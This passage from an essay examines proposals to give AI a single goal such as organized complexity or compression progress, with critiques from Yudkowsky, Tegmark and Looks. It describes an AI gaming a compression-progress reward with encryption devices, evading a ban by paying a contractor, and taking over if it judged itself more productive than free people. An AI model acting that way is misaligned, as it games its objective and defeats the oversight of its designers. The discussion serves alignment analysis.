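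The law gives Vidal and Delahaye a good reason to protect deep objects, because nobody can quickly replace one from shallow materials once every copy is gone. They add that organized complexity needs a long time to mature, but the law concerns steps of computation rather than years. Bennett notes that a very old rock may be shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. Conversely, a computer that runs a thousand times faster can produce an equally deep object in a thousandth of the time.

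### Preserve, augment, promote

Vidal and Delahaye's first imperative is to preserve organized complexity. In their view, people follow it when they maintain museums, protect endangered species and back up computer files. It does not require keeping everything. People do not miss vacuum-tube computers, because later machines perform the same functions, and nineteenth-century tables of prime numbers are no longer worth storing, because a modern algorithm can quickly regenerate them.

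A mathematician who proves a theorem follows the second imperative by adding complexity directly. The third imperative, recursive promotion, covers anything that helps preserve or increase complexity. Writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to be lost, founding a library protects the book, and helping a government collect taxes pays for libraries. The lock on the library door is valuable for the same reason, though it has little complexity of its own, and so is a stable climate, because it supports living things.

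Vidal and Delahaye argue that these rules recover many moral judgments people already hold. On their account, killing is wrong because each person is a complex product of genes, learning and experience. Members of an endangered species deserve special care because their complexity could not be recovered after extinction. Suppressing a scientific theory is worse the more well-informed effort it took to develop. Works of art are valuable for their rich structure, though a minimalist work that lacks such structure may still create new relations between itself and the world.

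Vidal and Delahaye's theory accounts for many familiar judgments with one quantity, organized complexity, which is a real achievement. It explains why the last copy of a book matters more than the hundredth. It also gives them grounds to condemn the destruction of a distant planet full of life, which they think a purely human-centred ethics could not provide. But agreement with familiar judgments shows at most that organized complexity and value often go together. People could have other reasons for protecting a rare bird, such as its beauty or the life it can lead. Vidal and Delahaye allow for a weaker use of their theory, in which organized complexity explains why people value things but isn't what makes those things good.

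This account of human life is weaker than it looks, because most of the computation behind any person took place over billions of years of evolution, and every other person also carries the results. Bennett notes in a 2012 essay that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of that history. If shared complexity counts only once, the death of one person among eight billion removes only the complexity unique to that person. That loss may still be large, since it includes a lifetime of learning, but it is much smaller than the depth of a human being considered alone.

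Vidal and Delahaye also notice that their principle, strictly applied, would at first sight make a genius more valuable than an average person. They reply that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would create serious social and political difficulties. On this reply, equality is a useful policy rather than a consequence of each person's depth. An AI that could avoid those difficulties would have no reason to follow the policy.

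### Five ways of adding up complexity

Anyone who wants to increase organized complexity has to decide whose complexity counts, and how. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and describe five possible goals:

- The global goal is to maximize the depth of everything taken together as one object.
- The additive goal is to measure each component separately and maximize the sum.
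- The egalitarian goal is to maximize the depth of the least deep component.
- The elitist goal is to maximize the depth of the deepest component.
- The product goal, which they call Nashian, is to multiply the depths of the components and maximize the result.

The global and additive goals treat copies differently. Suppose a book is a million bits long and has a depth of 10^12 steps. A program that prints two copies needs to do the long computation only once, and can then duplicate the result in perhaps a few million more steps. The second copy therefore increases the depth of the pair, which is what counts under the global goal, by only a few parts in a million. But it doubles the total under the additive goal if the two copies are in different components, so an AI with that goal could do very well by filling the universe with copies of one deep book.

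When components have different contents, the choice of goal determines how much inequality is acceptable. The table compares a world whose two parts have depths 9 and 1 with one whose parts both have depth 5. The global figures assume that the parts share no computation.

| Goal | Depths 9 and 1 | Depths 5 and 5 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | about 10 | about 10 | neither |
| Additive | 10 | 10 | neither |
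| Egalitarian | 1 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Elitist | 9 | 5 | 9 and 1 |
| Product | 9 | 25 | 5 and 5 |

Vidal and Delahaye associate the additive goal with distributing complexity evenly, but the table shows that it ranks the two worlds equally. They describe the product goal as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist goals. For a fixed total, the product goal ranks equal parts highest, but it can rank a somewhat unequal distribution higher if the total is larger. For example, it ranks depths of 9 and 3 above 5 and 5, because 27 is more than 25, while the egalitarian goal ranks them below.

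Every goal except the global one also depends on where someone draws the boundaries between components. Suppose an archivist encrypts a deep book by combining each bit with a coin flip, then stores the flips in one building and the encrypted text in another. Bennett points out that each string in such a pair looks random and is shallow by itself, but the two together are deep because anyone who has both can quickly recover the original. The sum of the components' depths is therefore close to zero if each building is a separate component, but no depth is lost if both buildings belong to the same one.

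Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the five goals. They argue that every ethical theory faces the same choice, since someone who wants to increase happiness must also decide whether to maximize total happiness, average happiness or the happiness of the worst off. That is a fair reply to a critic who prefers another theory, but a programmer would still have to pick one of the five, and an AI with the elitist goal would act very differently from one with the egalitarian goal.

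### An ethics for machines and extraterrestrials

Vidal and Delahaye intend their ethics for machines as well as people. They suggest that it may be possible and desirable for a utilitarian theory to use the growth of organized complexity as its utility function, the quantity agents should maximize. This would replace human happiness, which they value mainly as a means to survival and growth.

Vidal and Delahaye contrast their ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which covers all human beings but would probably make no sense to an inhabitant of another galaxy. Logical depth refers only to programs and running times, so any civilization with a theory of computation could define it. Vidal and Delahaye consider it an advantage that the definition doesn't refer to human beings, consciousness or meaning, because they think earlier attempts to base ethics on information relied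 on notions of meaning that are too hard to define precisely.

However, an extraterrestrial could understand the definition of depth without having any reason to care about depth. People understand prime numbers, for example, but feel no duty to write more of them down. To show that their ethics binds every intelligent being, Vidal and Delahaye would need an argument that a being indifferent to organized complexity is making a mistake. They offer a measure that any intelligent being could use and a list of human judgments that agree with it, but human judgments are weak evidence about what an extraterrestrial or an AI ought to value.

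Vidal himself has expressed doubts about ethical theories that tell agents to maximize a single quantity. In *Ethics and Complexity*, he and Heylighen criticize consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences, for assuming that people can predict consequences and state a clear, unchanging criterion of what is good. They argue that the world is too unpredictable and produces too much novelty for this to work. Their criticism applies to organized complexity as much as to happiness if a programmer turns either into a fixed utility function.

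### Murderers, dictators and airport novels

Vidal and Delahaye anticipate the objection that a murderer is as complex as anyone else and so deserves the same protection. They answer that the three imperatives work together and apply at several levels. The murderer has destroyed one complex being and may destroy others, so leaving him free would endanger society, but executing him would also destroy complexity. The aim is to preserve both the murderer and society, which they believe modern legal systems generally try to do.

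They compare a dictatorship with an equally complex democracy by looking at what each would produce in future. Democracies seem to them much more favourable to diversity, art and science. They accept that if totalitarian societies proved better at preserving organized complexity and creating more of it at every level, people ought to prefer them. This is consistent, but it makes the case for political freedom depend on a prediction. An AI might believe that it could run science and art more productively than free people do, and under this theory it should then take over.

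Another objection is that many people prefer an airport novel to a demanding novel by a Nobel laureate. Vidal and Delahaye reply that they never claimed people always enjoy what is most complex. If only one copy of each book remained and one had to be destroyed, even a reader who prefers the airport novel might choose to save the laureate's novel. The example separates value from enjoyment, but it doesn't show that depth explains the choice. The reader might save the laureate's novel for its insight into human life, without any idea how long a computer would take to generate either text.

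Another practical problem is that logical depth can't be computed in general. Vidal and Delahaye point out that the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which researchers still approximate for tasks such as filtering spam, and they expect similar tools to work for depth. They also acknowledge that it is unclear where an object's history begins. The computation behind a person could start at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. Bennett's relative depth partly solves this by measuring the computation needed to get from one specified object to another, but someone still has to choose the starting point.

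Depth is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity. A file compressor at least gives an upper limit on an object's Kolmogorov complexity. A fast program for the object gives no such limit on its depth, because the program doesn't count if it is much longer than necessary, and nobody may have noticed that it is. Bennett's 2012 essay explains that one can prove an object deep with exponential effort, but can never prove it shallow. An AI trying to preserve organized complexity could therefore never be certain that a file of apparent noise was safe to erase.

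## The case that no single measure of richness captures what matters

Vidal and Delahaye defend organized complexity partly by showing that it agrees with human judgments about books, species and murder. Yudkowsky thinks such agreement is little evidence of what an AI would do if it maximized the measure. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit in detail both human morals and the standards people use to revise them.

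He starts from the observation that people value many things that don't reduce to one another. A simple measure can still agree with them on every case they think of. But a powerful AI searches far beyond those cases, so the option that scores highest is likely to be one that nobody considered.

### Why human values resist a short description

The reference site Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates the variety of human values with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake. The list, as quoted in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, and "adventure and novelty". An AI that valued only interestingness would care about something close to the last of these but have no direct reason to care about the rest.

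A defender could answer that the AI would provide the other goods as means to its goal, since free people make more discoveries. But it would protect those goods only as long as nothing else worked better. Arbital considers the same answer for an AI that maximizes happiness. While it had little power, such an AI might give people more freedom because this would make them slightly happier. Once it had great power, it could get far more happiness from a vast number of brains set permanently to maximum pleasure, which would have no use for freedom.

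*Complexity of value* is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short set of rules can state them. Arbital contrasts values with factual knowledge, where a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and adjusting beliefs to the evidence, apply to every question. That is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If no such principles cover values, an AI that handled many moral problems well could still fail on an unfamiliar one.

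One argument for the thesis is that hardly any strings are compressible, so nobody should expect a thousand-byte description of human values to shrink to ten bytes. This argument is weak because it applies to strings picked at random, and human values did not arise at random. By the same reasoning, Newton should not have looked for a law of gravity. The history of failed reductions, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, is better evidence, though it can't show that every future attempt will fail.

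Arbital also allows an exception to its thesis, since a very short program might pick out human values by simulating evolution repeatedly, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out much like humanity. Human values would then be deep in Bennett's sense without being complex in Kolmogorov's. Arbital sets such programs aside because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard whole species of thinking beings. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that a programmer could realistically write and an AI could acceptably run.

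### From a sensible measure to an unwanted result

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who proposes a measure *U* and compares the options that come to mind. The one that scores highest on *U*, option A, is also good by the programmer's own standard, *V*, so the programmer concludes that an AI maximizing *U* will choose A and produce a good result. But the AI considers more options, including an option B that scores higher than A on *U* and much lower on *V*.

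For example, someone might tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The AI could produce many more smiles by turning all matter within reach into molecular smiling faces. Arbital applies the same analysis to Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, where the goal is compression progress and the expected result is art and science. A device that encrypts simple data and then reveals the key would score higher.

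Suppose the programmer thought of 1,000 options and the AI can compare a billion. If every option were equally likely to score highest, the chance that the programmer had thought of the best one would be one in a million. But programmers don't pick options at random, and some maxima are easy to guess. Anyone looking for the million-bit string with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity will soon think of something like a million zeros. The argument therefore only works for measures whose maximum is hard to foresee. Logical depth is very likely one of these, since nobody has a general method even for calculating the depth of a given object.

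People may also fail to look for alternatives they would dislike. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that the human brain searches mainly for solutions it would accept, so someone with a stuck jar never considers dynamite. This can't be the whole explanation, because chess players routinely find moves they would hate their opponents to make. Arbital's answer is that seeing a situation from another agent's point of view takes deliberate effort, which people may not make for an AI they feel warmly about. A simpler mistake is to confuse what helps with what works best, as Musk does when he compares a world with humans only to one without them.

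These arguments don't imply that discovery is bad. People who care about science can mistake the claim that it shouldn't be an AI's sole goal for an attack on science itself. Arbital calls this confusion the apple pie problem. Someone can like apple pie and still think a universe containing only apple pie would have little value.

Forbidding option B would not help much, because the next-highest option would often be a close variant of it. Testing might not reveal the problem either, since an AI under development may lack the means to carry out B. The argument is weaker if the AI doesn't maximize, and Arbital suggests limited tasks and less exhaustive search as partial remedies. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

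### Why an efficient agent need not get bored

Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that intelligence alone does not make an agent want variety, so an AI with a badly chosen goal can't be counted on to produce a varied future. Any agent with a goal has reason to explore until it finds a good way of achieving it. Once it expects too little improvement from further search, an efficient agent stops searching and repeats the best method it knows. His standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do a lot of research at first and then make paperclips in the same way forever.

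A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent has *N* days. Each day it either tries a new activity, whose value is a random number between 0 and 1, or repeats the best activity it has found. If it decides in advance to try *k* activities, it earns *k*/2 on average while trying them. The best of the *k* has an average value of *k*/(*k*+1), so the expected total is

*k*/2 + (*N* − *k*) × *k*/(*k*+1).

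This is highest when *k*+1 is about √(2*N*). An agent with 1,000 days should try about 44 activities and then repeat the best one for the other 956 days. It earns about 957 on average, while an agent that tried something new every day would earn about 500. An agent with a million days should try about 1,400 activities, which takes less than 0.2 percent of its time.

In an online discussion of *Complex Value Systems*, one reader objected that efficient optimizers do show boredom when they have explored little of what is possible. Another asked whether this was like saying that an optimizer experiences hunger whenever it has to eat to live. The first reader's objection has some force, because the calculation assumes that the world stays the same and that no activity can be worth more than 1. If an AI kept finding much better options for billions of years, its behaviour might look varied throughout.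 But the variety would depend on the improvements continuing, whereas people often want something new even when the old thing was better.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts against the idea that curiosity will make the future good whatever goal an AI starts with. It doesn't directly apply to Schmidhuber's agent, which is rewarded only for finding new regularities. Yudkowsky describes novelty much as Schmidhuber does, as having a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover.

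Accounts differ over which kinds of repetition matter. Yudkowsky points out that people don't mind repeating very simple activities, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as thinking, but want novelty at the levels in between. Playing one level of a video game forever would be boring, even if the colours changed slightly each time. An agent with a narrower idea of sameness might find each change of colour new. A compression-seeking agent might likewise find one efficient method for generating new patterns and use it forever. It would never repeat a pattern, but a human observer would see it doing the same thing all day.

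In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks whether we could run out of interesting things to learn. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered himself to enjoy carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because the character learned nothing from the last leg that he hadn't learned from the others. Learning something leaves less to learn from similar things. Someone can learn ideas from their first Rubik's Cube that apply to many other puzzles, but they will learn much less from their second.

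Yudkowsky still thinks the supply of novelty may be endless. He cites the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a simple computing machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. No single program can answer this for every number of states, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways. He concedes that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines, and replies that novelty is only one part of a good life. This concession counts against making novelty an AI's only goal, because the AI would have no reason to share the reader's reluctance.

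Some readers of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that people want as much novelty as Yudkowsky claims. One commented that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another said that some enjoy playing the same racing game thousands of times. If they are right, losing boredom might be less disastrous than Yudkowsky thinks, but a programmer would also have to decide whose taste for novelty to give the AI.

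### Complex values and complex outcomes

"Human values are complex" is easy to confuse with "complexity is valuable". Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* warns against assuming that complex values must lead to complex outcomes, and Dai adds that simple values don't necessarily lead to simple ones. All four combinations are possible:

| | Simple outcome | Complex outcome |
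|---|---|---|
| Simple goal | An AI fills space with paperclips | Players trying to win at Go develop an elaborate theory of the game |
| Complex values | A hermit weighs many considerations and chooses silence in a bare cell | Millions of people build a city |

Human values need a long description, but that is no reason to value things for being complex. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Complexity based moral values* compares complexity in morality to consistency in beliefs. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, the commenter argues, people value complex things, but the complexity is "a result, not a cause".

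Dai's distinction also means Yudkowsky cannot conclude that a universe would be dull just because the goal that produced it was short. An AI maximizing organized complexity might fill galaxies with machinery more intricate than any city, and a critic who objects to that future has to say what the machinery lacks.

A commenter on Arbital claims that people are plainly not ready to commit an AI irrevocably to one precise goal. The only exception he sees is some sort of complexity-maximizing view. But Vidal and Delahaye don't seem ready to commit to a precise version of that goal either, since they leave open which of their five ways of adding up complexity an AI should use.

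### Tegmark's survey of physical goals

The physicist Max Tegmark asks which goals anyone could define precisely enough for an AI to pursue across the whole future of the universe. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that tries to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It promotes compassion and church attendance until it learns that souls don't exist, and then its goal has no meaning. Words such as "interesting", "beautiful" and "good" could cause similar trouble, because they come from human evolution and may have no rigorous definition. Tegmark therefore looks for quantities that an AI could define in terms of arrangements of particles:

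- Entropy, which is roughly physical disorder.
- The fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria.
- Causal entropy, a stand-in for the range of future opportunities, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer consider the hallmark of intelligence.
- The AI's ability to predict the future, in the spirit of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.
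- The computational capacity of the universe.
- The amount of consciousness, which Giulio Tononi identifies with integrated information.

Tegmark rejects maximizing entropy because it would leave a uniform universe in which nothing changes. He objects to maximizing consciousness by asking whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than nine billion happy ones. He concludes that nobody has yet identified a final goal that is both definable and desirable. In his view, humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent AI with a precise goal could probably achieve it more fully by eliminating them.

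Tegmark's list of goals doesn't include compression progress or logical depth, although two of its entries resemble them. Predicting well and compressing well are closely related, but an AI could make the future easier to predict by making it monotonous, and Schmidhuber's agent would gain nothing from doing so. Computational capacity measures what machines could compute, even if they never compute anything, whereas logical depth depends on the computation needed to produce an actual object. Tegmark's objections therefore aren't enough to reject either proposal.

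Tegmark's claim about humans is also too strong, because one of his own examples contradicts it. If the goal is to put as much matter as possible into human form, humans are the best solution by definition. The result might be a universe packed with miserable people, and a programmer would have to add a great deal to the goal to ensure they lived well. His claim is more plausible for goals with short descriptions, where it comes close to the thesis that human values are complex.

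Tegmark suspects that an AI might not keep its original goal. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but people understand this and use contraceptives. An AI that came to understand itself might likewise find its programmed goal banal and look for ways around it. If the original goal was a bad measure, though, the new one might be no better. People who use contraceptives are acting on preferences they already had, but an AI built around one measure may have no better preferences to act on.

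### Strange futures and worthless ones

Tegmark treats the survival of humanity as a test of whether a goal is desirable, which Larry Page would probably call prejudice in favour of our own species. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky considers the same charge against his own view, that a galaxy full of agents quite unlike humans might find great value in goals of their own. He replies that he would welcome a civilization of strange beings with pleasures he could not share and life stories he could not understand. He expects such a future if things go well, but something dull that nobody would mourn if human values are not passed on.

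He adds that wanting a rich and surprising universe is a human value. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have it, and a wonderful future will not appear unless some agent that wants it works to create it. This argument is strong against anyone who expects good results from letting machines evolve freely, but weaker against Vidal and Delahaye, who propose to give the AI a version of this value. They could agree with Yudkowsky about paperclip maximizers and still believe that organized complexity describes what makes a strange future good.

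*In Praise of Boredom* makes Yudkowsky's position less parochial but harder to defend in its strictest form. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from human morals, so a valuable future can't strictly require that inheritance. Yudkowsky could reply that each quality would take a long specification to describe, as his own account of boredom shows, and that an AI is unlikely to acquire all three by chance.

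An unforeseen result can still be good. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. Its programmers were delighted, because they wanted it to win. To argue that a result is worthless because nobody had it in mind, a critic needs the further premise that outcomes which score very high on the measure usually lack something that value depends on.

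Yudkowsky's version of this premise is that value is fragile. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a friend's ten-digit phone number, where getting nine digits right doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend. *Value is Fragile* imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom and replays its best experience forever. It also imagines a mind that cares about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything, so it just gives itself the feeling.

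Whether value is fragile depends on how different goods combine. Suppose a future contains five goods, each at level 10. Losing one good entirely reduces the future's value from 50 to 40 if the goods' levels are added, but from 100,000 to zero if they are multiplied. Some goods may well combine by multiplication, but a world without music could still be worth having. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one good whose loss alone would make the future worthless, so a critic of a particular measure of richness still has to show that it omits such a good.

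Omissions are more serious when goods compete for resources, because an AI that values only one of the five goods has reason to take resources from the other four. If it moves all 50 units into that good, the product of the five amounts falls to zero, but their sum stays at 50. Someone who thinks goods add up could therefore accept a universe devoted entirely to discovery, as long as the AI was making real discoveries and not just scoring well on a measure of discovery.

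An AI might also produce goods it doesn't aim at. A participant in the discussion *On the fragility of values* points out that nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, yet the modern world makes a great deal of it. But people make carbon dioxide because burning fuel is a cheap way to get energy, and they would make less if they had a cheaper way that produced none. Similarly, if friendship were a by-product of an AI's search for interesting data, the AI could easily replace it with a better source of such data.

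The same discussion includes a more reassuring argument about an AI that maximizes the sum of human values and some foreign goal. Suppose human values can contribute up to 100 units and the foreign goal between 0 and 1. The AI's best option must then contain at least 99 units of human value, because otherwise the option best for humans would have a higher total. But the argument assumes that a programmer has written human values into the goal correctly, and a single measure of richness was supposed to make that unnecessary.

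If value is so fragile that a small difference in values makes a maximized future worthless, one person's ideal future might also be worthless to someone with slightly different values. Yudkowsky's requirement that the AI inherit human values would then leave open whose values it should inherit. Anyone who thinks people with different values could share a good future has to accept that a future can be good even if the AI's values were specified with some errors.

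Vidal and Delahaye reply more directly that an unforeseen way of producing more organized complexity would be a discovery rather than a failure. However, much of their evidence for this view is that it agrees with human judgments about familiar things. If almost everyone judged the deepest object an AI could build to be worthless, Vidal and Delahaye could reject that judgment, but they would then lose much of their reason for trusting the measure.

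## Whether compression progress can be had from worthless puzzles

Critics have described an unforeseen maximum in more detail for compression progress than for the other goals. Yudkowsky raised it with Schmidhuber after the talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and recounts the exchange in *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Yudkowsky agreed that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said that a machine that encrypted streams of ones and zeros and then revealed the key would raise the agent's score far more. In Arbital's version, the machine also picks the key at random, so the agent can't know it in advance.

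Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection with Looks in the same year. As Looks reports it, a pseudorandom generator turns a key of *n* bits into a sequence of 2^*n* bits. An agent can find no pattern in the sequence, so it records the whole thing. The agent then reads the key and replaces the sequence with the key and the generator's short program. Raising *n* makes the saving arbitrarily large.

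The two versions are nearly equivalent. A common way to encrypt a message is to combine it, bit by bit, with the output of a pseudorandom generator. If the message is all zeros, the result is that output.

### One round with the device

Suppose an AI builds a small device that contains a standard cipher and a source of physical randomness, such as the thermal noise in a circuit. The device draws a 256-bit key, keeps it hidden and uses it to encrypt eight billion zeros, which produces a gigabyte of data that looks like noise. The AI records all of the data. Its compressor finds no pattern, so the record grows by eight billion bits, and the AI has so far received no reward for compression progress.

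Then the device displays the key. The old compressor would need 8,000,000,256 bits to store the output and the key. The new compressor stores the key and a note, perhaps 100 bits long, that the cipher produced the preceding gigabyte from that key. In the first round it must also store the cipher's program, about 10,000 bits. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same record, so the reward is very nearly eight billion bits. The device then draws another key, and the next round begins.

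An ordinary computer can produce about a gigabyte of such data per second. At that rate, the AI would need a little over ten hours to make 3 × 10^14 bits of progress, assuming it doesn't recheck its whole history after every round. By Schmidhuber's estimate of what a brain can record, that is the most progress a human could make in a lifetime. The AI would need only about a gigabyte of spare storage, because the record shrinks almost to its previous size by the end of each round.

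An observation can never yield more bits of compression progress than it contains, and the device's output yields more than 99.9999 percent of that limit. Scientific data usually yield much less. Suppose an AI could already predict half the bits in a gigabyte of telescope images, because most of the sky is dark, and another third were random noise from the detector. Then at most a sixth of the gigabyte could turn into progress. If the amount an AI can observe limits its reward, it should choose the device over the telescope. This is a serious problem for the prediction that an AI seeking compression progress would devote itself to science and art.

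Understanding the cipher doesn't help the AI predict the next stream without the next key. The device therefore works like an endless supply of Schmidhuber's red boxes, though a defender might expect the AI to get bored once it understood how the device worked.

The key explains one gigabyte of the device's output and nothing else, because the device generated it at random and will not use it again. Newton's law, by contrast, shortens the record of how past apples fell and also predicts how the next one will fall. Schmidhuber wanted to compress the past because its regularities usually help to predict the future, but his reward measures only the compression, on the assumption that it will be useful.

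### Which agents the objection applies to

Looks shows that the objection depends on how an agent scores a description and which descriptions it can find. Suppose first that only the length of a program counts. The AI can then describe the stream briefly without seeing the key. It stores the first 256 or so bits of the stream, with a program that tries every key until one reproduces those bits and then uses that key to generate the rest. The search would take an absurd amount of time, but this measure ignores time. The resulting description is about as long as one that contains the key, so an ideal compressor would save almost nothing when the device revealed the key.

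Schmidhuber's other measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Without the key, the program has to test 2^255 keys on average. If each test takes about 2^8 steps, the search takes 2^263 steps, which adds 263 bits. With the key, the program only has to write out the stream, which takes about 2^33 steps and adds 33 bits. Learning the key therefore saves 230 bits. The table leaves out the cipher's program and a few bits of instructions, which hardly affect the savings.

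| Agent and measure of cost | Bits needed before seeing the key | Bits needed afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot search the keys; length only | 8,000,000,000 | 256 | about 8 billion |
| Ideal compressor; length only | 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Ideal compressor; length plus log₂ of running time | 256 + 263 = 519 | 256 + 33 = 289 | about 230 |

For a key of *n* bits and a stream of *L* bits, the saving in the last row is roughly

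*n* + log₂ *n* − log₂ *L*.

In Rayhawk's example *L* is 2^*n*, so writing out the stream takes almost as long as searching the keys, and the gain is only log₂ *n* bits. This is Looks's result that the gain is at most logarithmic in *n*. For a 256-bit key the gain would be 8 bits, but the stream would be about 10^77 bits long, far more than any machine could record. With a stream of realistic length the gain is larger, though still tiny compared with eight billion.

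Looks considers one long sequence, but an AI could do much better under the same measure by changing keys more often. Suppose each key encrypts only 512 zeros, and the device reveals the key before starting the next stream. A description without the key must either copy out the stream or incur the penalty for searching for the key, so each revealed key saves over 200 bits, and the AI observes only 768 bits per puzzle, including the key. A gigabyte of these puzzles would contain about ten million keys and yield about two billion bits of progress. Penalizing the logarithm of running time therefore changes which device is best but doesn't remove the incentive to build one.

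No real AI could carry out the ideal compressor's search. Looks's most important observation is that Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't try all the keys. The first row of the table describes their situation. Faster hardware would not help much, because each bit added to the key doubles the work of searching but adds almost nothing to the device's work.

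A designer could remove the reward for revealing the key by crediting the AI with the search program in advance, since the AI could write that program down even though it could never finish running it. But this would also remove the reward for doing mathematics, because a program that searches through all possible proofs is also short, so the AI would get credit for every provable theorem before proving any of them. Schmidhuber's theory rewards thinking because an agent with limited computing power can have data without yet seeing how simple they are, and the encryption device earns reward for the same reason.

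### Agents that invent their own tasks

Schmidhuber evidently knew of the objection, since Yudkowsky raised it with him in person and Looks thanks both Schmidhuber and Rayhawk for helpful discussion. His recent work is relevant to the objection but doesn't address encryption directly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study systems that invent tasks, learn from them, then invent more. Such a system has to choose its tasks before it knows what they will teach. They therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort, whereas the 2008 formula measures progress the agent has already made.

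They track how the shortest known description of a string shrinks as the agent spends more computing time on it, and count each sudden drop as a discovery. They prove that, under two general assumptions about which strings an agent is likely to meet, the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially as the search goes on without one. They also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs) for up to 100,000 steps each. There too, strings that had recently become more compressible were the most likely to become more compressible again.

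Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that, other things being equal, an agent should continue with whatever has yielded progress most recently. This is sensible for an AI trying to crack the cipher on its own, which should give up because it would see no progress for an extremely long time. But if the device reveals its keys, the AI's last success is always recent, so by the same rule it should go another round. Many existing methods use the size of recent progress instead, including, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber note, one that Gaven and colleagues published in 2025 for agents based on language models. An AI using such a method would find the device even more attractive.

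The revealed key is also what Herrmann and Schmidhuber call interesting in context, because it is a new object that lets the agent describe its existing data more briefly. By itself the key is 256 bits of noise, but it shortens the record by eight billion bits.

Proponents of compression progress answer the complaint that their account ignores the content of what an agent studies. They say an agent can learn to expect different amounts of progress from different kinds of data, such as mathematical proofs and noisy recordings. That would improve the AI's forecasts, but it would not fix the problem with the device, because an AI that understood the device perfectly would correctly expect eight billion bits of progress from the next round.

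A more promising idea appears in their discussion of future work. Living things and the weather seem to offer discoveries at many levels, each of which raises new questions, so a designer might reward only progress that comes at many levels. But an AI could manufacture these levels by encrypting different parts of a file with keys of 30, 40 and 50 bits and leaving itself to find them. At a billion keys per second, trying every possible key would take about a second for the shortest, eighteen minutes for the next and thirteen days for the longest. The AI would keep making discoveries as it kept searching, much as researchers do in a branch of science.

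None of this has happened in an experiment. Herrmann and Schmidhuber measured the outputs of programs and did not let an agent choose what to build. A practical system could drift towards such devices only if its search found them, and present methods mostly look for progress among tasks that people would recognize as tasks.

### Forbidding puzzles and discounting the AI's own data

Designers could forbid the AI to make puzzles for itself, but an AI tends to replace a forbidden option with a close variant, which Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy in the talk that MIRI published. For example, an AI forbidden to build encryption devices could pay a contractor to build them. It could also collect disks on which other people had encrypted a lot of empty space, and then try to find the passwords.

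A broader ban would cover these cases but also much that the designer wanted to keep. Physicists build particle colliders to produce data that make little sense until someone analyses them. Composers write pieces whose patterns they don't fully grasp until they hear them played. Schmidhuber's competing modules learned from experiments they had designed. If the ban covered everything the AI made in order to learn from it, the AI could learn only from what it came across.

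A designer could instead allow such puzzles but give no reward for data the AI caused. The designer would then have to define "caused", and Yudkowsky shows how difficult this is when he discusses a different proposal, penalizing an AI for its side effects. An AI might begin with a crude picture of the world in which its actions affect only a few things. Once it learned about gravity, it would realize that every particle it moves affects every other particle within reach. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing doesn't solve the problem either, because small disturbances can completely change the weather a year later. All later weather data would then count as caused by the AI.

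Under a strict definition, the AI could still study light from distant stars, which would have arrived anyway, but it would get nothing from chemistry, where nearly all the data come from experiments. A looser definition would allow puzzles that people made at the AI's suggestion. Reducing the reward for self-made data would not be enough either. At one percent of the usual reward, each round with the device would still be worth 80 million bits.

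Looks suggests weighting progress by how much the data matter to people, but the criterion would then depend on human judgment. A designer who wants to avoid that could instead change what the agent learns about.

### Rewarding knowledge of how the world works

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Their agent, called KL-KSA, tries to find out which of many possible worlds it is in. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which may involve chance, and assigns a probability to each. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, gives the reward for an observation *e* as

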